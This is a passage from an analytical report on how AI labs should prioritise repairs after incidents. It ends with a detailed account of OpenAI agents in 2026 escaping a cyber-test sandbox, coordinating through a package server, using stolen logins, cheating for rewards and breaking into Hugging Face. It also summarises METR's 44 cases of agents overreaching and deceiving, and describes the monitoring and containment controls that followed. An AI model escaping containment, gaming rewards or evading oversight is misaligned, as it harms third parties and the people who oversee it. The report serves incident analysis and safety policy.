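That comparison exaggerates the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the larger number counts candidates, most of which no outsider had reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, so the fair fix rate for early November is about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rested on a misreading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that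 confirmed patches had reached 629, or about 12%, by the end of the month.

Even 12% leaves a long queue, and maintainers also have to check each report. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Over the same period Anthropic fixed thousands of issues in its own systems, where it could assign its own engineers. A lab that uses AI to look for misbehaviour in its agent will probably also find issues faster than it can fix them. Its tracker would then hold far more than ten serious issues, and the lab could be unable to keep a promise to fix everything that looked as bad.

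Waiting for an attack has also become riskier. According to CISA's figures from 2021, 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited were used on the day of disclosure. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical-records system online. Attackers were exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. As of 4 December, none of the system's flaws was on the KEV list. Anthropic plans to set shorter deadlines based on severity alone, cutting the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

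### Whether AI failures follow the same pattern

Security teams can rely on past attacks because they have records of so many, while the lab has one incident. The third version of EPSS drew on 6.4 million observations, each recording an attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day.

Attackers also copy one another. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can run it against thousands of companies, so an attack on one company is a useful warning to the rest. For example, if a hidden instruction on one website makes the lab's agent leak a file (issue 2), other websites can use the same wording the next day. Criminals could also publish harmful software packages under names that agents tend to install (issue 9). An attack of either kind on any company's agent is a good reason to move the repair for that issue to the top of the list.

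Nobody imitates the agent's failure to make backups, but that kind of accident can still recur widely because every copy of the agent tends to behave the same way. If a thousand customers use it, the first overwritten file shows that the other 999 customers are at risk too. A lab with that many customers could build something like EPSS from its logs by counting how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs and how often it ends in harm. It would have to restart the counts for each new model, but they would build up quickly for anything that happens every day.

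An exploited-first rule fails for rare and very large harms because it delays fixes until someone has been harmed. Suppose a lab has ten issues, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year in total, but the first incident would take 100 years on average. Until then, the lab's list of issues that had already caused harm would probably be empty, and it would fix nothing. A company can sensibly leave an office server unpatched until an attack is reported elsewhere, because that first attack is survivable and affects someone else. Neither may be true of a disaster caused by an AI system.

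The 1.4% figure for published software flaws doesn't carry over to AI misbehaviour either, and there is no similar figure for AI. Attackers ignore most software flaws, but many of those flaws are hard to exploit or are in programs that hardly anyone runs. The lab may still have good reasons to leave an issue open.

### Ranking repairs by what they cost

Equally severe issues can also take different amounts of time to fix. After the incident, the lab with moderate confidence in its ratings (*a* = 1, *b* = 10) expects issue 1 to cause 0.18 failures a year and each of the others 0.09. Suppose issue 1 takes ten weeks to fix, because the lab has to retrain the agent and change how the whole company stores passwords, while each of the others takes two weeks.

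Dividing the first number by the second gives the risk removed per week of work. It is 0.018 for issue 1 and 0.045 for each of the others, so the issue that caused the incident comes last. For a single team that works on one repair at a time:

| Plan | Weeks of work | Expected failures a year removed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 only | 10 | 0.18 |
| Issue 1 and five others | 20 | 0.64 |
| The nine others, without issue 1 | 18 | 0.82 |
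| All ten | 28 | 1.00 |

If the lab has 20 weeks, it should fix the nine issues that didn't fail. If it has 28 weeks, it can fix all ten. The expected number of incidents during those 28 weeks is 0.35 if it starts with issue 1 and 0.26 if it leaves issue 1 until last. Working on all ten in rotation is worse, at 0.41, because no fix is finished until about week 20.

So repair time here is a stronger reason against fixing only the cause than against the wide repair. But this result depends on how much the lab learned from the incident. A lab that had only guessed at its ratings (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 1) would now expect 0.55 failures a year from issue 1 and 0.05 from each of the others. Fixing issue 1 would prevent 0.055 expected failures a year per week of work, and fixing any of the others would prevent 0.025, so the lab should fix issue 1 first even though it takes ten weeks.

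A lab may also have reason to skip an issue if the repair would cost more than the damage it prevents. Suppose each incident does $1 million of damage, a week of engineering costs $10,000, and the lab expects to replace the agent's model within a year, making the repair obsolete. Fixing one of the nine prevents about $91,000 of expected damage in that year and costs $20,000. Fixing issue 1 prevents $182,000 and costs $100,000. Both are worth doing. But if issue 9 turned out to need ten weeks, because somebody had to vet every package the agent uses, fixing it would cost $100,000, more than the damage it prevented. The lab would do better to leave it for the next model, even though staff rated it as serious as the rest.

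The same arithmetic can justify fixing minor issues. If an issue costs the company $10,000 a year and takes half a day to fix, fixing it removes risk at twice the rate of fixing a serious issue that takes two weeks. A strict severity threshold would leave the minor issue unfixed.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

An incident can change the actual risk from issue 1, as well as the lab's estimate of it. The analysis so far leaves this out because it treats issue 1 like any other issue on the list. If news reports explain how the agent got in, people who want to cause damage may try to make it happen again, for instance by leaving passwords where they know an agent will find them. The chance of a recurrence would then be much higher than the 0.18 chance of another accident.

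The lab also has obligations to the customers whose records it deleted. A contract or a regulator may require it to fix what went wrong, however the issue ranks. A second deletion would be harder to defend in court, since the lab could hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen one. But legal risk is also a reason to fix the other issues. Staff rated nine of them just as serious in the tracker, so a lawyer for the next victim could ask why the lab left those open after an issue with the same rating had caused harm.

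Customers are likely to forgive a new kind of failure more readily than a repeat of the last one. If a repeat would drive many of them away, the lab should count losing them as part of the harm from a repeat.

Any of these could make issue 1 the top priority again. In the moderate case, its expected damage would have to be 2.5 times as large for a week of work on it to prevent as much damage as a week on the others. A lab that fixes issue 1 first should be able to explain where that factor comes from. Otherwise it is probably just reacting to the most recent event, which is the habit Hochstein complains about.

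### Three Mile Island and the cost test

In nuclear regulation, a very wide repair was followed by a reaction against it. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also reduced the cooling but noticed the problem in time.

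The NRC used the Three Mile Island accident to correct weaknesses across the nuclear industry. Its 1980 action plan went much further than relief valves and training operators to recognise a leak, and also covered control-room design, staffing, instruments and emergency planning. It required plants to protect their control rooms from toxic gas, which had played no part in the accident.

Plant owners objected to the number and pace of new requirements. In 1981 the NRC set up a committee to review proposals that would affect many plants at once. In 1985 the agency revised its *backfit rule*, which covers changes to plants that already have a licence. A court struck down that version in 1987 because it left unclear whether the NRC could consider costs when deciding how much safety was enough. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

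Under this rule, NRC staff who want to impose a change on a plant must normally show that it would substantially increase protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. They don't have to justify the cost if the plant breaks an existing requirement, or if the change is necessary for adequate protection, which is the minimum level of safety the NRC requires.

The lab could copy this arrangement. It might decide that no known issue may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of permanently harming more than 10,000 people, and repair anything above that limit however long it takes. It would repair the remaining issues only if the benefit justified the cost. This deals fairly well with the weakness of cost ranking, where a small error in a very small probability can make an essential repair look like a waste of money. The lab would have to set the limit before an incident,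 because afterwards someone who wants a cheaper repair could easily argue for raising it a little.

The history also shows that a wide repair can begin without a severity ranking and have one added later. In this case, that led to several years of argument and a good deal of work that might not have passed the later test.

### Repairs that nobody finishes

Another drawback of a long list of repairs is that organisations don't finish it. Google's engineers found that important items from their postmortems stayed open almost as long as unimportant ones. CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop cited a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish was 43 days.

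Suppose the lab fixed its ten issues at the typical company's rate of 15.5% of the open ones each month, and no new ones appeared. One or two would be expected to remain after a year. At the 6.6% rate of the slowest quarter of companies, more than four would remain. A lab that set out to fix every issue of equal severity could therefore still have nearly half of them open when its next model comes out.

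This is a reason to start fewer repairs at once, but it isn't clear that a shorter list solves the problem, because lack of staff, old equipment and unclear ownership can delay three repairs as easily as ten. The KEV list is already short, drawn up so that organisations could concentrate on it. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counts 1,814 entries in total, equal to less than 2% of the number of flaws researchers published in 2026 alone. Organisations still left most of the list unfinished.

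### Temporary restrictions that cover many issues

Interim measures can reduce the risk from all ten issues without the need to repair them all at once. Successive federal security orders have relied on them. Under the 2019 order, an agency that missed a deadline had to list the interim steps it was taking. Under the 2021 order, it had to take a system off the network if it couldn't fix it in time. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can change a flaw's deadline under the 2026 order by removing the system from the internet.

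Tenable applied the 2026 rules to CISA's data on published flaws and found that one such step, taking a system out of public reach, could move 76.7% of them into the group that can wait for the next upgrade. Tenable sells tools for finding exposed systems, so it has an interest in the result, but the reasoning is sound because an attacker can't easily use any of the flaws on a machine they can't reach.

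The lab could do something similar in a week by making the agent work on copies of the company's data, letting it run only while someone is on duty, and requiring a person's approval before anything reaches a live system. Suppose this halves the failure rate of every issue. It would remove 0.5 expected failures a year for one week's work, 11 times as much per week as the best repair. If the lab spent the next 28 weeks on the ten repairs, leaving issue 1 until last, it should expect about 0.15 incidents over the whole period instead of 0.26. The restriction would also protect against some weaknesses nobody has found yet, which no repair from the tracker can do.

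The lab might settle the argument about issue 1 by blocking logins with unissued passwords on the first day and postponing the ten weeks of retraining until it has dealt with the other nine issues. The block would meet the most urgent demands of customers and regulators.

Restrictions reduce the useful work the agent does, and a person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will soon approve them without reading. All ten issues would also depend on the same few safeguards, so a gap in one safeguard could expose the lab to several issues at once. A complete pause, such as those OpenAI imposed in 2026, avoids that problem but is hard to keep up for 28 weeks.

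The greater danger is that the lab lifts the restriction too early. Fewer incidents happen while it is in place, so the repairs seem less urgent, and the people who want the agent back at full speed have a stronger case every week. If the lab removed the restriction after fixing only issue 1, the expected rate would go back up to 0.82 failures a year.

To guard against this, the lab can write down at the start which repairs must be finished before it lifts each part of the restriction. For example, it would end the night-time ban only when the agent had a working overnight monitor, and restore direct access to live data only when the fixes for issues 1, 4, 6 and 8 had passed their tests. The lab also needs to set a date for fixing each issue it postpones. Federal agencies may leave their least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade, and the lab's nearest equivalent is its next model release.

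## What AI incident databases and reporting laws record

The lab can carry out an equal-severity repair because it has a tracker with ten rated issues. A regulator, customer or rival lab checking the repair would have to rely on what the lab had published or reported. They would need to know which issues were open before the agent deleted the records, how serious staff thought each one was, and which ones the lab later fixed. Public records of AI incidents contain very little of this information.

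### What gets into a database

Human editors write the entries in the AI Incident Database from news articles, court filings and company statements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the database aims to make similar incidents less likely. The database held just over 750 incidents at the time. By mid-November 2026, its newest entries were numbered as high as 1828.

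The AI Incident Database accepts only specific events in which an AI system played an important part. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the "near harm" that the database accepts more narrowly than a near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

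Under this rule, the editors would probably leave out a case where the agent tried the stolen password but its built-in filter blocked the login, even though the agent would have behaved just as badly. They also normally exclude errors confined to testing, so they might leave out the deletion of a test copy too.

The database has a separate category, "issue", for harm that has not occurred yet or that nobody has detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explained that reports of such harm had piled up in the review queue because the definition of an incident was too "eventy". The category could include something like issue 9, the unchecked software packages, but only if somebody had written about it publicly.

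The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a similar pair of terms, incident and hazard. An incident requires harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts this definition. A hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD's monitor collects both automatically from news articles, which is presumably why it has roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD counted about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026.

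The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them, including by how severe the harm was. The classifications are useful for sorting incidents by severity, but they are based only on public reports.

Those reports often leave out even basic facts. An early classification scheme in the AI Incident Database recorded whether each event did harm or was a near miss. Of 100 incidents, 41 did harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

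### One incident in two databases

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the break-in:

| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Description | The models used a flaw in a server that supplies software packages to get past the limits of the test environment. They reached Hugging Face's live systems and the test solutions before the company stopped them. |
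| Editor's notes | Six dated notes, from the escape in early July to an outside reconstruction in September |
| Incident date | 11 July 2026, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account |
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI, plus general labels such as "AI agent system developers" |
| Harmed parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Implicated systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, an unidentified unreleased model, OpenAI's testing infrastructure and several others |
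| Reports | 12, including three responses from the two companies |
| Variants | None |
| Similar incidents | One, in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances |

The entry summarizes what happened well, but it has no field for severity or for what OpenAI knew beforehand. One of the 12 attached reports is a New York Times article about two employees who had warned executives about security months earlier. A reader can learn about the warning by opening the article, but a researcher can't use the entry's fields to find every incident that followed a warning.

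The entry also has the label "Responded". Atherton and McGregor count many actions as responses, including updating a model, paying compensation and starting an investigation. So a reader can't tell from the label whether OpenAI fixed the cause, fixed anything else or checked that the fixes worked.

The monitor's page on the same event, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has a severity field, but its entry is "AI incident", which only distinguishes the event from a hazard. An AI-generated explanation classifies the break-in as disruption of critical infrastructure, while the field for types of harm lists economic and reputational damage. Neither entry would help anyone decide which of OpenAI's other problems had looked equally serious. The nuclear and aviation methods at least produce a score that analysts can compare with those of other events.

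### Repeats and rates

The database links repeats through its "variants" field. A variant is a new event that involves the same system and has substantially similar causes and harms. Similar-cause repair uses a looser test, which could also link the lab's stolen password to an open browser session.

Counting the variants that occurred after a company announced a fix could in principle show how often the fix failed, but Atherton and McGregor's rules make this difficult. Editors can give a repeat its own entry if grouping it would hide something important, and they avoid calling an event a variant when nobody has identified the system. A product may also keep its name while the model behind it changes completely. Nobody seems to have published a recurrence rate for AI incidents comparable to the figures for cloud outages.

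Recorded causes are often too vague to match one incident to another. Ezell and colleagues discuss two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. In one, the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misidentified a stop sign. A broad classification could easily make the second accident look like a repeat of the first, although the two need different repairs.

The databases also don't record how often a system ran without failing. Suppose one agent has two recorded incidents in 1,000 tasks and another has ten in a million. The first has fewer incidents but fails 200 times as often, once in 500 tasks compared with once in 100,000. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without this kind of usage data, which usually only the developer or the company using the agent has.

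Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the database had added 148 entries from May to July, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and gone back through the local press. Other countries may have had just as many incidents that nobody looked for. The database is also likely to miss failures inside private companies, possibly including the lab's deleted records.

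A lab can still check the databases to see whether its known issues have caused trouble elsewhere. Atherton's list includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, which resembles issue 3. In another entry, someone reportedly hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate an AI system, much as in issue 2. If the lab had rated either issue low because it seemed far-fetched, it would now have a reason to raise the rating, though it couldn't tell from one entry by how much.

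### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues think investigators need much more information than the public databases collect. They divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, *contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, and *cognitive errors* are mistakes the agent made in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. In the lab's incident, the three might have been training that rewarded finished jobs, a password in a readable file, and the agent's wrong conclusion that it was allowed to use the password.

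To test such explanations, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs.** These include the instructions the agent received, the outside material it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact version of the model, a record of recent changes and, for serious cases, a way to run the same system again.
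- **Details of the agent's tools.** They need to know what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what errors occurred.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Public notices describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Without the logs and the details of the fix, outsiders can't judge whether it was adequate or how much risk is left.

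Labs may delete some of the evidence soon after recording it. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the lab deleted its logs after 30 days, it couldn't check whether the agent had picked up stray passwords two months before the incident, and it would lose the precursors that could have been its best evidence about issues 2 to 10.

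Their list is designed to explain one incident. It doesn't include the developer's issue tracker or past severity ratings, although the test results and safety measures they want developers to keep could show some of what a developer knew.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, proposed a wider investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answer to the last question would help in judging ex ante severity as well as outcome severity, because it concerns what the behaviour could have led to.

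METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so a company would have to choose its first repairs before it had the results.

### METR's list of 44 cases

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which is closer to a public list of known issues. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The report describes 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, for example by leaving its test environment, gaining extra permissions or inventing results.

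METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR thinks most of the 24 public cases happened during real use rather than in tests. A case didn't need to have caused harm to be listed.

METR scored each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid being caught). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A language model then placed each case within its level.

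These scores depend on what the agent did, not on how much damage followed. METR assigned the report's scores before July, so knowledge of the break-in couldn't have influenced them. After a failure, a company could use the scores to find earlier cases that had looked as bad.

But the list alone would be a poor basis for fixing every known issue that looked as serious beforehand. Several of the events it records may come from one weakness, and thirteen cases involve the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. The scores also don't measure how often each behaviour happens. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review, so nobody can work out a rate from the 18 it included. METR also can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or didn't report.

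METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely, but no agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. A company that read the list in May could therefore have reduced the risk from many issues by improving its monitoring, without deciding which was the most serious.

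### When the law requires a report

Nearly all these records depend on someone choosing to publish. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules specific to general-purpose AI that require companies to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. After reporting an incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate it, and the investigation "shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". Both requirements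 concern the incident itself, so fixing only its cause would probably satisfy them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also requires them to report the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. A draft quoted by Ezell and colleagues included the first two but not the patterns.

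Under the code, a developer may also have to update its written case that a model's risks are acceptable if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines that case. The incident or near miss can involve a similar model. This resembles NASA's decision after *Challenger* to make engineers argue each waiver again. The developer has to reconsider the wider risk, but it doesn't have to fix every issue that looked as serious as the cause beforehand.

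California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The fourth applies, even if no harm results, when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to produce it is exempt. The law counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

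A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident. The state's form must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to give a cause, a fix or a list of other known issues. Large developers must also publish how they respond to such incidents, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due even if nothing has gone wrong, so they could cover issues that haven't yet caused an incident, but only those that pose a catastrophic risk.

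SB 53 wouldn't require the lab to report its deleted records, because nobody was hurt, the loss was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive the lab.

New York's legislature first passed a broader rule in the June 2025 version of its RAISE Act, which covered events such as a critical failure of a model's controls if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits are required whether or not an incident has occurred. If an audit covers the company's issue tracker, the auditor could ask why the company had left a serious issue open.

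A regulator checking for equal-severity repair could require the developer's issue tracker as it stood the day before the incident, and again six months later. But this would give staff another reason to rate issues low or not record them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems manage both to help an industry learn and to hold companies to account, for much the same reason that Google keeps its postmortems blameless. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system for the FAA and guarantee reporters' anonymity. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee in AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and the details of a known issue could easily identify the developer.

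## How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident of 2026

On California's form, a developer has to give only a short statement of what happened. OpenAI has published far more about how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, including what its staff had seen and changed in the weeks before. The company had to decide several times how much to repair, first after smaller incidents that seemed to hurt nobody and then after the break-in.

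The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but could fetch software packages from a shared server. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

### From the first warning to the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the incident to training runs that spring. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on the package server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to access the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access.

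OpenAI describes no repair at this stage. Although this was already an incident, no service had failed and no customer had lost anything, so staff may have relaxed, as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. OpenAI later investigated and found that agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins on 13 and 26 May.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

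The agents' own traffic overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day found signs of the takeover. Over two days they rebuilt the server, cancelled the agents' credentials, removed a credential that many runs had shared, and blocked the weak points they knew about. They also limited the kinds of request that agents could send, and reported the flaw to the server's maker. This was close to fixing the cause alone. Agents had been getting online for about six weeks before the outage prompted a fix.

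The repair didn't address the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response didn't know about the message board or its significance, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. Rebuilding the server erased the board only as a side effect. Agents could still reach the server, the training that had rewarded their behaviour hadn't changed, and nobody was monitoring their written reasoning during these tests.

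The new blocks seem to have worked at first, since three early attempts to get online through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were online again through a different weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

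Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's staff connected the break-in to their own agents only on 20 July, while following up another alert.

### Whether a wider repair in early July would have helped

OpenAI says the flaw that agents used on 8 July was previously unknown, so fixing every known issue that had looked as serious as the cause two days earlier, on 6 July, would not have covered it. A few people knew that agents were messaging each other and going online without permission. But OpenAI hasn't published a severity rating for that behaviour from before the break-in, or a list of the other issues open at the time, so outsiders can't tell what such a repair would have included.

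A similar-cause repair could have drawn on more evidence. If the July responders had known what the other team saw in May, they could have asked why agents kept using the package server for things nobody intended. They could then have removed the server or kept the evaluation switched off, and OpenAI did both two weeks later. Either step would have closed the route the agents took, but Hugging Face might still not have been safe. Agents had also got online through a second service in May, and they needed only two days to find a way around the July repair.

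OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents openly described in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they work. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they let the run continue after receiving one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

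### Containing the agents

OpenAI's response after 19 July was much broader. Within a day or so, staff stopped the running tests, blocked ExploitGym from starting again, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. They cut off the research environment's outgoing network access and later removed the package server from it.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the activity. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the family still in use and shut it down too.

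On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. A week later it reported the first results of a search for the same behaviour elsewhere, similar to a nuclear operator's extent-of-condition review. The search found that agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts during other tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) added that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test.

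### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI found four patterns behind the agents' behaviour. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

The impossible tasks appear to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A rough calculation from these figures suggests an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can buy.

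OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that rule-breaking rose during training. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools, which sometimes earned them a high score. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it copied the original and was rewarded for it. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

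OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide. This is the kind of accident Cook describes, and it may never recur in the same form. But a habit that grows during training will carry over to other tasks, even if those conditions never coincide again. OpenAI therefore had good reason to change both its training and the server the models had exploited.

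### What the August plan repairs

OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. To contain agents, OpenAI is blocking direct internet access for risky research jobs and putting them behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure shouldn't let an agent out. It is also building tools that use its own models to look for gaps in these controls.

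OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the training or test.

The alignment measures include rewarding agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. There is some evidence that learning from failures in this way works. OpenAI had earlier paused the long-running model that kept trying to leave its sandbox and turned the model's failures into tests. The company found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

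OpenAI is drawing up severity-based triggers for incident response. They cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs, and getting around another company's security. An attempted escape counts even if it fails, so staff could escalate it without waiting for damage. Under such a rule, the sightings in May should have reached someone with the authority to stop the runs.

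OpenAI doesn't classify its measures by the size of the repair, so the labels in this table are an interpretation:

| Measure | Date | Size of repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared credential and block known weak points | 5–6 July | Cause-only | Closed routes that agents had just used |
| Block ExploitGym | 20 July | Cause-only (interim) | Stopped the one test involved |
| Remove the package server from the research environment | From 20 July | Similar-cause | Also removed access to any flaws in it that nobody had found |
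| Stop training the main model and its derivatives | 25 July | Similar-cause (interim) | Related models might have the same habits |
| Restrict network access across research clusters | August plan | Similar-cause | Covers other services that could offer a way out |
| Reward agents for stopping at broken tasks | August plan | Similar-cause | Applies to impossible tasks of every kind |
| Monitor reasoning for many kinds of misbehaviour | August plan | Partly equal-severity | Includes serious behaviour with other causes, such as sabotage |
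| Set severity-based triggers | August plan | Partly equal-severity | Judges how serious the behaviour is, but starts a response and not a repair |
| Pause training of the latest models | August | Partly equal-severity (interim) | Suspends many risks at once, whatever their cause |

Most of the lasting changes fix problems with causes similar to the incident's. The three measures that go further cover many serious problems, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it ranked its known issues and fixed all those as severe as this one. Monitoring for sabotage, for example, makes it easier to catch a model that tends to sabotage, but it doesn't remove the tendency.

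OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it hasn't listed the ones that remain. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has left unfixed an equally dangerous issue unrelated to cheating or escapes.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spend six days at its offices. Their visit led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material came from 7 to 13 July. The material included more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

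That week, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

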